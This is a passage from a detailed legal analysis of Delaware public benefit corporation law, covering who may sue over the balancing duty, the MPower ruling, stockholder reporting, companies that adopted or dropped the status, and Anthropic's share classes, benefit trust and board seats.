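Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery, under section 284 of the DGCL, to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. A PBC that had used its status as a front for years might fit that description. It is unsettled whether merely neglecting the balance would, and the company would argue that section 367 bars anyone who doesn't own stock from bringing such a suit. The attorney general could answer that a suit to revoke a charter does not enforce the balancing duty.

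Even if the argument succeeded, revocation would be a poor remedy. It would end the corporation, affecting its employees and customers, without making the directors weigh anyone's interests better. An attorney general has much more precise control over a charity, which is why OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general rest on its nonprofit parent and not on the company's PBC status.

### The argument over who should be able to sue

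The model act behind most other states' benefit corporation laws is only slightly more generous to plaintiffs than Delaware law. It allows the company's duties to pursue public benefit to be enforced only through a special suit called a "benefit enforcement proceeding". The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class of the company's shares, or a holder of 5% of its parent company can bring one. Being a beneficiary does not by itself give someone the right to sue, and the company cannot owe damages for failing to produce a public benefit.

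If Delaware adopted the model act's rules, a single director could sue without finding stockholders to join in. At Anthropic, that could be a director the trust elected. A company's charter or bylaws could also give other people the right to sue, such as an employee council or an environmental group, an option section 367 doesn't contain. But the model act has no $2 million alternative for listed companies, and it requires stockholders to have held their 2% at the time of the conduct in dispute. At a company of Anthropic's size, the model act's rule for stockholders would be far stricter than Delaware's.

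The case for letting only stockholders sue is strongest when a company's purpose is as broad as Anthropic's, which covers all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, one plaintiff could claim that the company was releasing its models recklessly, while another claimed that it was moving too slowly and withholding useful medicine. A competitor could also sue by claiming to be affected. The directors could not be sure of satisfying any of them, and the company would pay legal fees each time. Investors would demand a discount for the risk or insist on an ordinary charter, so there would be fewer PBCs. The minimum shareholding required to sue similarly screens out stockholders who sue mainly to obtain a settlement.

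These are good reasons not to give everybody the right to sue, but they don't show that stockholders are the right people to have it. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, has long made this point. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he argued that we can predict how directors will behave by looking at who holds power over them. Under the DGCL, stockholders alone elect directors, vote on mergers and sue over breaches of duty. Strine therefore thinks it naive to expect directors to put other people first, and he urges those who want that result to change the law instead of pretending it already allows it.

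In an earlier article, *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014), Strine welcomed benefit corporations because they turn consideration for others from an option into a duty. But he saw that the duty still depends on stockholders, who keep the votes and the right to sue. If stockholders mainly want higher returns, most of the pressure on directors will be to deliver them.

Anthropic's directors depend less on investors for their seats than Strine's argument assumes, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. But as at other Delaware public benefit corporations, only people with a financial stake can sue over the balance.

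Reformers have proposed several ways to give power to people other than shareholders. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that Congress did not pass, would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to consider all their stakeholders. It would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors but left enforcement suits to shareholders. If Strine is right about what motivates directors, the board seats would have mattered more than a right to sue.

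A public regulator oversees Britain's community interest companies, which must serve a community and are limited in what they can pay their owners. The regulator can sue in a company's name and can appoint or remove its directors. This avoids large numbers of private claims and lets the regulator act before anyone has been injured. The arrangement suits small social enterprises with restricted profits. But an official who could remove directors at one of the world's most valuable companies would face heavy political pressure, and Delaware would have a motive to discourage that official from acting, because it earns a large part of its revenue from corporate fees.

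Minnesota gives the state a smaller role. Its benefit corporations must file an annual report, and the secretary of state revokes the status of those that don't. That works as a check on companies that value the label, but it also lets a company that no longer wants its benefit purpose drop it simply by not filing.

Delaware's legislature could make a more modest change by borrowing the model act's rule on named enforcers. A charter could then give a particular person or body the right to sue over the balance, with no minimum shareholding. Anthropic could name the LTBT, and another company could name a university or a patients' group. Directors would know in advance who might sue them, so the worry about lawsuits from strangers would mostly disappear. Like a supermajority clause, though, the right would exist only at companies whose founders and investors agreed to include it.

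## What the balancing duty demands and how a court reviews it

Under section 365(b) of the DGCL, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested, and if the decision wasn't so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. To win, a stockholder with enough shares to sue has to show that at least one of these conditions was missing. The judge won't ask whether the directors struck the best balance.

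As of early December 2026, only one Delaware decision appears to address the balancing duty, the July ruling about the student lender MPower. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that courts had given no direct guidance on PBCs before that ruling. The case ended before trial, so no Delaware court has yet found that directors neglected the duty, or cleared them after hearing the evidence.

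### The MPower case

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the judge, Nathan Cook, sets out the facts as the stockholders alleged them (Cook, 2026). MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money by selling shares. Two investment funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock offered $20 million more, on terms that would let them convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

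The board gave the decision to three directors with no ties to the funds. This committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited competing offers in March. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal on 28 March without one.

The plaintiffs held nearly 30% of the common stock, far more than they needed to sue. Their main objection was that the adviser had not looked hard enough for a better deal, which concerns only the stockholders' financial interests. Their complaint contained nothing about whether the committee had considered MPower's students or anyone else. They did not argue until a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected the argument because plaintiffs can't add allegations in a brief, and because they had no facts to support it. They had never used section 220 to ask for the company's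 records.

The only precedent is therefore a dispute about price in which the balancing duty came up late. No Delaware court has yet ruled on a claim that a board sacrificed its public benefit for profit. There may have been private settlements or records requests that never reached a court.

### Informed, disinterested and not wasteful

The statute does not define "informed". Cook used the usual corporate law meaning: directors must learn all the material information reasonably available to them before they decide. At a PBC, that information has to cover all three interests the board must balance. This is the most useful part of the opinion for a plaintiff who cares about the public benefit, because a board that studies revenue forecasts at length but never asks how a product might affect its users is informed about only one of the three.

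Cook did not settle how careless the directors would have to be. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, the tougher test that courts often apply to sales of control, a plaintiff need only show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves fell outside the range of reasonableness. The MPower plaintiffs failed under both. A product launch is not a sale of control, so a plaintiff challenging one would probably have to show gross negligence.

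The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested. In other cases, directors can rely on a rule the legislature added to section 365(c) in 2020, under which owning stock is not by itself a conflict of interest. Without this rule, a director with $20 million of stock would arguably have a conflict in every decision that set profit against the public interest. Few boards could then use the protection in section 365(b), because companies commonly pay directors partly in stock. But under the rule, a court will usually disregard stock ownership, the most common reason a director might have for favoring profit.

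Being an investor's board nominee is not enough to show a conflict either, as Cook noted about two MPower directors whom one of the funds had chosen. A plaintiff needs something more specific, such as a job with the investor or a payment that depends on the decision.

Cook read the last condition, about sound judgment, as a ban on corporate waste. Waste is very hard to prove because the company must have received essentially nothing for what it gave up, and MPower got a loan it urgently needed. The waste test also poorly suits claims about the public benefit, because it is based on what the company received, and a company whose board puts the public at risk for revenue still receives that revenue.

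None of these conditions requires a court to decide how much each interest should count. If two AI developers have the same evidence about the same risk, one board can delay its model for two months and give up $400 million while the other releases its model, and both can meet the conditions. To set these weights, a court would need a common unit for measuring dividends, users' privacy and a small chance of a catastrophe, and the statute doesn't supply one.

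The outcome is less clear if directors openly refuse to balance at all. Section 365(b) does not list actual balancing as a condition. Read literally, it might protect directors who carefully studied the danger to the public and then decided to consider only profit. The MPower plaintiffs argued that a committee that does no balancing loses the protection, but Cook did not have to decide this because they had not properly alleged that the committee failed to balance. A court would have good reason to agree with them, since under section 365(a) the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the interests. The craigslist directors lost partly because they openly disclaimed the aim that the law set for them, and well-advised PBC directors are unlikely to make a similar mistake by declaring that they will consider only profit.

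A court might review a sale of control more closely. Under the "PBC enhanced scrutiny" that Cook left for a later case, it might consider whether the balance itself fell outside the range of reasonableness. He also cites a 2014 article in which Frederick Alexander and coauthors thought a court might review whether directors had obtained a reasonable total value from a deal, but defer to them on how to divide it between stockholders and the public.

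### Damages and injunctions

If the directors meet the conditions in section 365(b), the law treats them as having done their duty, so there is no breach for a court to remedy. This protects anyone accused of helping them, so Cook also dismissed the claims against the two funds.

A plaintiff who shows that a condition was missing must still overcome exculpation, the charter protection against damages that section 102(b)(7) allows. At an ordinary corporation, a plaintiff may do so by showing that the directors acted in bad faith, which includes knowingly ignoring their duties. Cook thought a PBC plaintiff could conceivably allege bad faith by claiming that the directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance.

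Section 365(c) mostly prevents plaintiffs from using a failure to balance to get around a charter provision that shields directors from damages. For this purpose, the failure is not bad faith if there was no conflict of interest. The same rule applies under section 145, which lets a company cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. Before 2020, a PBC had to put this protection in its charter, but now every PBC has it unless the charter provides otherwise.

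Cook left open whether any board member's conflict matters or only that of the directors who made the decision. Even if there were a conflict, the plaintiff would have trouble proving a loss when the company made money from the decision.

Exculpation bars only money damages, so a court could still issue an injunction, as Goodwin points out. The court could block a decision before the company carried it out, or order the board to reconsider with the information it had lacked. A court would probably be reluctant to do the balancing itself, because section 365(a) assigns that to the board.

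An injunction is useful only if it comes in time. The MPower plaintiffs sued more than four months after the deal was signed. The court refused to speed up the case, and the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction at the hearing in April 2026. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, an injunction would come too late to stop others from running it.

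### A board that releases a risky model

An imaginary AI developer is a listed PBC with the usual charter protection. Its head of safety tells the board that a new model gave useful help with a dangerous biological task in 6 of 100 trials, and asks for eight weeks to improve the safeguards. The finance chief replies that the delay would cost $900 million because a large customer would move to a competitor. The board votes five to two to release the model, and a fund with $5 million of stock sues the next morning.

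On these facts, the fund would probably lose. The safety objection helps the directors because it shows that they knew about the risk when they voted. They heard both sides and preferred the revenue. The decision isn't waste, because the company received something valuable, though many people would call it reckless. If the model later hurt someone, that wouldn't by itself change the result, because a court looks at what the directors knew when they decided.

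Other facts could change the outcome:

| Additional fact | Likely effect on the fund's claim |
|---|---|
| The directors questioned both executives and ordered extra monitoring after the release | Makes it weaker |
| The minutes mention only revenue, but the directors had read the safety results | Helps a little, since it suggests they did no balancing |
| The directors refused to look at the safety results | Makes it much stronger, since this may be gross negligence |
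| The chief executive hid the worst results from the board | Depends on whether the directors asked sensible questions |
| All five directors who voted for release own company stock | None by itself |
| Three of the five are executives of the customer that wanted the model | Makes it much stronger, and damages become possible |
| The directors knew that the release would break a safety law | Gives the fund a strong claim of bad faith, even at an ordinary corporation |

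These are predictions from the statute and one opinion. The row about the minutes is the most uncertain, because it depends on whether section 365(b) protects directors who knew about the public's interests but gave them no weight.

The directors of a real AI developer could hardly claim that evidence of public danger was immaterial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A board that approved a powerful model without asking for any safety evidence would have to explain why it ignored a risk the company had described to investors.

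Competition could make such decisions more common. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, suggested to the Associated Press that American developers might rethink some of their safeguards as they face less restricted Chinese models. She thinks a public benefit commitment is really tested when it starts to cost money.

### The statement to stockholders

Most stockholders will never sue, but every PBC has to report to them. Under section 366 of the Delaware Code, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include:

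- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has chosen to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The company doesn't have to publish the statement, use an outside standard or hire an auditor, though its charter or bylaws can require publication, a third-party standard or more frequent statements. Sections 361 to 368 set no penalty for a statement that is late or lacks detail. A stockholder could ask a court to order the company to provide a missing statement, and directors who knowingly misled stockholders would breach their general fiduciary duties. But a board that sets easy objectives and honestly reports that it has met them has met the reporting requirement.

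Anthropic does more than the minimum. It has made Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that it will publish one every year. The report is organized around five "pillars":

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
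- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

Anthropic words these goals as if they were already true. On its web page for the *Public Benefit Report*, the company explains the first as a world in which developers can build and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms".

Anthropic chose the pillars itself. Amodei describes the report as setting out "how we define success", and section 366 leaves objectives and standards to the board. The pillars also describe the state of the world more than the company's conduct. AI could weaken democracy because of what other companies or governments did, even if Anthropic acted responsibly, and things could go well even if it acted carelessly. Amodei acknowledges part of this when she writes that in some areas the company can succeed only by working with others.

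The foreword does contain concrete facts. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, an aid organization used it to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

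Stockholders can use such facts to judge whether the product does good, but the facts give them much less information about how the board balances competing interests. In all of these examples, people benefited by using Claude, so the same activity served the public benefit and the company's commercial interest. To judge the balancing, a stockholder would want to know about decisions where the two conflicted, including how often the safety staff asked for a delay, how often the board agreed, and how much revenue the company gave up. Targets would also be harder to adjust afterwards if the company announced them a year in advance.

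Kreps has a related worry about who chooses the measures. She told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe their work is good for humanity, and so may not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), though section 366 does not require one. Because the trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, the board would have a stronger reason to listen to public criticism from them than from an outside consultant. But the commentary is not an audit, which would check the company's figures against a standard that somebody else had set.

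### Permission or constraint

Lawyers and commentators can read the balancing duty mainly as permission for directors to give up profit. They can also read it as a constraint, because directors have to inform themselves about the public's interests and report on what they have done.

The MPower ruling mostly supports the first reading. Stockholders complained that directors had not worked hard enough to protect the stockholders' financial interests, and the directors won under a section that exists only for PBCs. Richards Layton calls section 365(b) "a statutory business judgment rule". Simmerman and colleagues conclude that informed, disinterested directors with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility.

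Anthropic's plans for a public benefit fund show how valuable that permission can be. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price if the percentage refers to outstanding shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic says it keeps inside the company work that has both public and commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits. The fund could do things with less obvious commercial value, such as giving money directly to particular groups of people. The board of an ordinary corporation could easily defend the discounts as good business, but it would find a gift of tens of billions of dollars much harder to defend.

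But the same permission covers decisions that favor profit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin pointed to $500 billion of computing deals and to a new safety policy that dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied that the policy change was necessary for flexibility, and he listed choices that he said had been commercially costly, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. An informed board without conflicts could lawfully have approved all the decisions that Calvin and Amodei cited.

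The case for the second reading is based on what happens before anyone sues. Since directors must be informed about all three interests, their lawyers will want evidence that they were. The law firm Akerman drew this lesson from the MPower case and advises PBC boards to record the balancing in their minutes, which stockholders may later obtain under section 220. A board that does this needs somebody to prepare a paper on how a decision would affect the public, and a director with doubts can insist on discussing it. At an ordinary company, a director who raised harm to outsiders would have to connect it to stockholder value.

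The balancing duty does constrain boards, but only weakly. A board can meet it with a well-drafted paragraph in the minutes. The MPower plaintiffs said there was no sign of any balancing, but they lost because they had the burden of alleging facts. Anthropic evidently wanted something more. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the trust to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance properly when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond it.

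The duty as the law stands is better described as a permission, though one case decided on the pleadings is too little to support a firm conclusion. The other reading would be considerably stronger if a suit survived a motion to dismiss because a board's records showed no consideration of the public. A company can also make the duty stricter through its charter, which can treat a failure to balance as bad faith, exposing directors to damages, and can require public statements measured against a third party's standard. Directors would probably resist the bad-faith provision, since they would be the ones paying the damages.

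## Which companies have adopted or dropped the status

Delaware and other states count public benefit corporations together with other corporations in their published statistics. For that reason, Dammann (2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*) thinks it is impossible to say how many private ones exist.

Partial counts give a sense of scale. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* covers the 55 companies that adopted the status in Delaware in the first three months it was available, in 2013. The latest government figure Dammann found is at least 2,144 benefit corporations across all states in April 2015. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) cites the academic Ellen Berrey's count of 7,704 formed between 2010 and 2018, some of which will have closed since. Delaware could evidently publish a total for its own public benefit corporations, because its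 Secretary of State gave Dorff and colleagues a full list.

### Listed companies

Listed companies are easier to count because they file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dammann searched those filings up to the end of 2023. The first listed PBC was Laureate Education, an international operator of private universities, which sold shares to the public on 1 February 2017. Laureate and all the other companies in Dammann's count are Delaware companies.

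| Listed PBCs | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly listed | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ended SEC registration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total at end of period | 1 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 17 |

The new listings in this table add up to 20, although Dammann's text gives 19. The total of 17 is nearly three years old. Since then, Anthropic has joined the list, and stockholders of the shoe company Allbirds have voted to leave it.

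New PBC listings jumped in 2021, which was a boom year for all new listings. The number of initial public offerings in the United States fell from 1,035 that year to 154 in 2023, and new PBC listings fell too. The 2020 amendments, which lowered the vote required to become a PBC, may therefore not have caused the 2021 jump.

Of Dammann's nineteen companies, nine went public through a conventional share sale, five by merging with a listed shell company, and two by listing their existing shares directly. Some of these sixteen may have been PBCs from the start, in which case the lower voting threshold made no difference to them. Others converted later. Warby Parker was not a PBC when Dorff and colleagues checked Delaware's records in November 2020, so it probably converted under the new majority rule before the end of 2021.

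The other three companies converted while listed, one of them by becoming the subsidiary of a listed PBC. Wilson Sonsini knew of no such conversions between 2015 and July 2020, so the amendments may have helped. Three is still very few, given that more than half of all listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

### Veeva's conversion

Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, describes itself as the first listed company to convert to a PBC. It announced on 13 January 2021 that 99% of voting shareholders, including most of its largest holders, had supported the change (Veeva, 2021). The conversion took effect on 1 February. A post on the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2021) raised the question of whether public stockholders liked PBCs more than people had thought.

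The vote is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Holders of Veeva's ten-vote shares had roughly 60% of the votes at the time, so they could have passed the proposal alone. The company also asked its investors to give up very little. Veeva said the new status would align its legal duties with values it already held, such as customer and employee success. The proposed charter would have required directors to balance stockholders' returns against the interests of customers, employees, partners and communities. A software company that wants to keep its customers and staff would consider most of those interests anyway.

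Veeva probably didn't need the easier vote that the 2020 amendments introduced, though it may have encouraged the board to go ahead. Veeva executive Paul Shawah said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) that management first came across the form in 2014 and began discussing a conversion with the board 18 months before the interview. That puts the first board discussions in mid-2019, when the law still required a two-thirds vote. If 99% of the votes cast were in favor, Veeva would have passed the old test with a turnout of a little over 67%.

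The board's support seems to have mattered much more. In 2021 stockholders proposed that 15 other listed companies convert, and all 15 companies recommended voting against the proposals. Faegre Drinker reports that support was generally between 1% and 3%, with a high of nearly 12% at Yelp, the review site. One of the companies' objections was the cost of legal and regulatory review. Even if a proposal had passed, it would only have been a request to the board.

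### Who invests in private PBCs

Dorff and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary profit-seeking investors would fund PBCs. Mainly using the commercial database Pitchbook, they checked every company on Delaware's list for funding between 2013 and 2019, except Laureate, which they left out because it was much larger than the rest. They found 707 funding rounds, worth more than $2.5 billion in total, at 295 companies, including MPower, the student lender in the 2026 court case.

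Dorff and colleagues ranked investors in public benefit corporations by the total size of the rounds they took part in. Nine of the top ten, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, aimed purely at financial returns. Ten companies received more than half of the money invested, and the insurer Lemonade alone received about $480 million.

The researchers then compared these deals with about 22,000 investments that the same investors had made in other companies. PBCs raised less, and the gap widened as companies grew:

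| Stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised smaller rounds after the researchers controlled for funding stage, company age, industry and year. The researchers suggest that investors may have been limiting their exposure to an untested legal form. Investors' dislike of the old two-thirds exit vote, which Goodwin describes, could also explain the smaller rounds, since that vote applied throughout the study and a fund gets closer to a sale with each round. Comparing later rounds before and after July 2020 would help test this second explanation.

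Consumer businesses made up a third of the funded companies but received half the money. This could mean that customers reward companies for the status, or that companies use it as cheap advertising, which critics call purpose washing. Dorff and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right.

The study is also a poor guide to AI developers. Anthropic's initial public offering raised about thirty times as much as the study's 295 companies together raised in seven years. Investors who accept a benefit purpose so they can invest in a company like that may not care much about its legal form.

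### What listed PBCs put in their charters

*The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) examines the purpose statements in the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and finds most of them too vague and aspirational to have much legal effect or to reliably check the company. A company with a very vague purpose has little reason to delete it, which may partly explain why so few formal exits have come to light.

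Dammann looked at whether companies had used their own charters to make up for the weak statutory rules. He compared the charters of the nineteen PBCs with those of 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years. Only four of the PBCs required a supermajority to drop the status. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a supermajority for some other change but not for dropping the status, as Veeva and Warby Parker do. None of the nineteen made it easier for stockholders to sue over the public benefit.

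Dammann is still fairly optimistic. Nine of the nineteen companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which can protect a purpose that the founders support, and twelve had a B Lab certificate or operated through subsidiaries that did. Sixteen had at least one of these features or a supermajority clause. Companies whose law firms had worked on earlier PBC listings were more likely to have protective charter terms, but most firms had worked on only one PBC listing. Dammann concludes that companies and their lawyers are still learning, and that legislators should wait before tightening the rules.

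The count of sixteen out of nineteen is generous, because a certificate records only how a company has behaved so far, as Dammann acknowledges, and founders with extra votes can use them to remove the purpose. Companies with a serious commitment may also look for lawyers who know the form, which could explain the finding about law firms. Only four of the nineteen companies have a legal barrier to dropping the status, and the Allbirds vote shows that such a barrier can do little.

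### Allbirds

Companies that drop PBC status are harder to count than companies that adopt it. No public register records them, and a private company doesn't have to announce the change. Listed companies do have to tell their investors, but there have been only about twenty listed PBCs, nearly all of which listed in 2020 or later. Three of them had ended their SEC registration by the end of 2023, but they did not necessarily drop the status, because a company can leave the stock market and remain a PBC. Etsy, the online marketplace, doesn't count as a company that dropped the status, because it lost only a B Lab certificate.

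Allbirds, a well-documented case, sold shoes made of wool and recycled materials, and its benefit purpose was environmental conservation. Dorff and colleagues used it as their example of a PBC that appealed to ordinary investors, and quoted its chief executive calling the status a "win-win" for shareholders and the environment.

By 2026 Allbirds' shoe business was losing money. In March the company agreed to sell the business and the brand name for $39 million, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 1% of the company's peak market value in 2021. On 15 April Allbirds announced up to $50 million of financing for a new business renting out computing power for AI. It also asked stockholders to remove its public benefit purpose.

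In the proxy statement it sent to stockholders before the vote, Allbirds said that the computing business "would be less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". The board had also considered how PBC status might affect the company's financing and strategic options. The board could have proposed a purpose suited to the new business, such as running data centers on clean power, but it proposed that the company become an ordinary corporation.

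The proposal needed two-thirds of all outstanding votes. On 3 June stockholders cast 26,898,660 votes for it and 28,038 against, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The yes votes were about 85% of all outstanding votes.

The two-thirds requirement was easy to meet because the company's Class B shares, which might have protected the purpose, had ten votes each and carried about 80% of the votes. If every Class B holder voted yes, the yes votes came from only about 46% of the shares, so with one vote per share and the same turnout, the proposal would have failed even under a simple majority rule.

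Allbirds' directors still had a balancing duty when they recommended the change. They cited the company's new strategy, its financing and strategic options, and other factors they considered relevant, and concluded that the change was in the best interests of the company and its stockholders. They did not list the environment, employees or customers, but the proxy statement says the list is not exhaustive, so the omission doesn't prove that the board ignored them. A stockholder with enough shares to sue could still reasonably have asked for the board's minutes.

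At the meeting, stockholders used two of the ways to end a benefit purpose. They approved the sale of the shoe business to a buyer that took on no balancing duty with it, and an amendment that would turn the remaining company into an ordinary corporation. Stockholders who disagreed had no appraisal rights in either case. The board could still abandon the amendment before filing it. On 17 June the company changed its name, and Reuters' *Allbirds rebrands as Smartbird in AI pivot* (2026) reports that its shares had risen more than fivefold after it announced the move into AI.

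Dammann worries about a different kind of exit, in which a PBC gives up substantial profits for its purpose, its share price falls, and a hostile buyer takes control, drops the purpose and resells the company for more. At Allbirds, by contrast, the original business had failed, and the environmental purpose no longer had much to do with what the company planned to sell. Allbirds is therefore weak evidence of whether investors would force a profitable company to give up its purpose, but it does show that a board and the holders of a dominant class of stock can complete an exit within two months of announcing it.

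### xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit status with much less publicity. It was a Nevada company, so Delaware's rules never applied to it. xAI took the status in 2023, the year Musk started the company. The Decoder reports that it incorporated with the aim of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". This is the general purpose in the model act, and Nevada law also required an annual public report.

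xAI ended its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to Nevada state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change became widely known at least a year later, when CNBC reported on filings found by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By then xAI had merged with Musk's social network, X.

In the meantime, people still described xAI as a benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) called both xAI and Anthropic benefit corporations on 5 May 2025, and Musk's lawyer described xAI the same way that month in a court filing against OpenAI. A Dailymotion summary of the CNBC report suggests that the lawyer did not know xAI had dropped the status. If the lawyer could miss this for a year, users of xAI's chatbot had little chance of noticing.

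The group that found the filings accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. xAI never published the impact reports expected of a benefit corporation, but that alone doesn't prove bad faith. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by J. Haskell Murray in which only 8% of the benefit corporations sampled had produced a report. xAI may have wanted the status for its reputation, or may have adopted it sincerely and then found it inconvenient.

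A private Delaware PBC could drop the status just as quietly, since it would not have to tell its customers or the press. Outsiders would also have one fewer warning sign than in Nevada, because the biennial statement goes only to stockholders and the public would not notice if it stopped.

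## Anthropic's benefit status, trust and founder share

Anthropic could not drop its benefit purpose as quietly as xAI did, because a listed company has to tell its investors about such a change. The board would have to propose the change before stockholders could vote on it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors. One share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so once the board had proposed the change, the founders could approve it on their own unless Anthropic's charter requires a special vote to amend the purpose clause.

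Until October 2026, outsiders knew little about these arrangements. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report published on 22 October, described a trust that could fill board seats and block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the filing's 33 exhibits include five charter and bylaw documents and the trust and founder agreements.

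### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on the exchange.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
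| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however much other stock the founders own and however many new shares Anthropic issues. By contrast, a founder at Meta or Warby Parker who sells or gives away ten-vote shares usually loses votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports a warning in the filing that buyers of Class A stock will usually have no influence on the result of a stockholder vote.

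Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven did so, they would together own about 2.5% of the outstanding stock and still control the general vote. They would have less personal reason to put profit first, but they would also bear very little of the cost if they managed the company badly.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the required majority as a majority of the *continuing* founders. On that description, four founders have to agree today, but two could be enough after four founders had left.

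If Amazon, Google or another partner sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts into Class A. This would spread the 49.9% over more shares without changing the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its public benefit fund. That is more than 5% of the outstanding shares, so Anthropic evidently measures its 5% commitment against a larger share count. Class N stock carries no general vote, so the fund probably has no say in whether Anthropic keeps the purpose that the fund exists to serve.

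Class E stock gives employees a vote but no financial stake. Popular AI says the vote covers "specified protections", and Rijo reports that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. The vote seems to matter mostly for changes to the trust.

### The seven board seats

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an account by a pseudonymous writer, sets out who elected the directors shortly before the listing. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock, which outside investors typically buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

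After the listing, the general vote elects all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders have a majority in that vote, which now also fills the seat that belonged to the preferred investors. The trust kept its four seats, but Zinner reports that filling one of them requires an additional approval.

Who gives that approval could decide who really controls the board. If directors elected by the founders give it, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats with people of its own choosing. The founders also fill three, and both sides must accept the seventh director. Even an independent-minded director chosen this way might be less likely to resist the founders than someone the trustees had picked alone.

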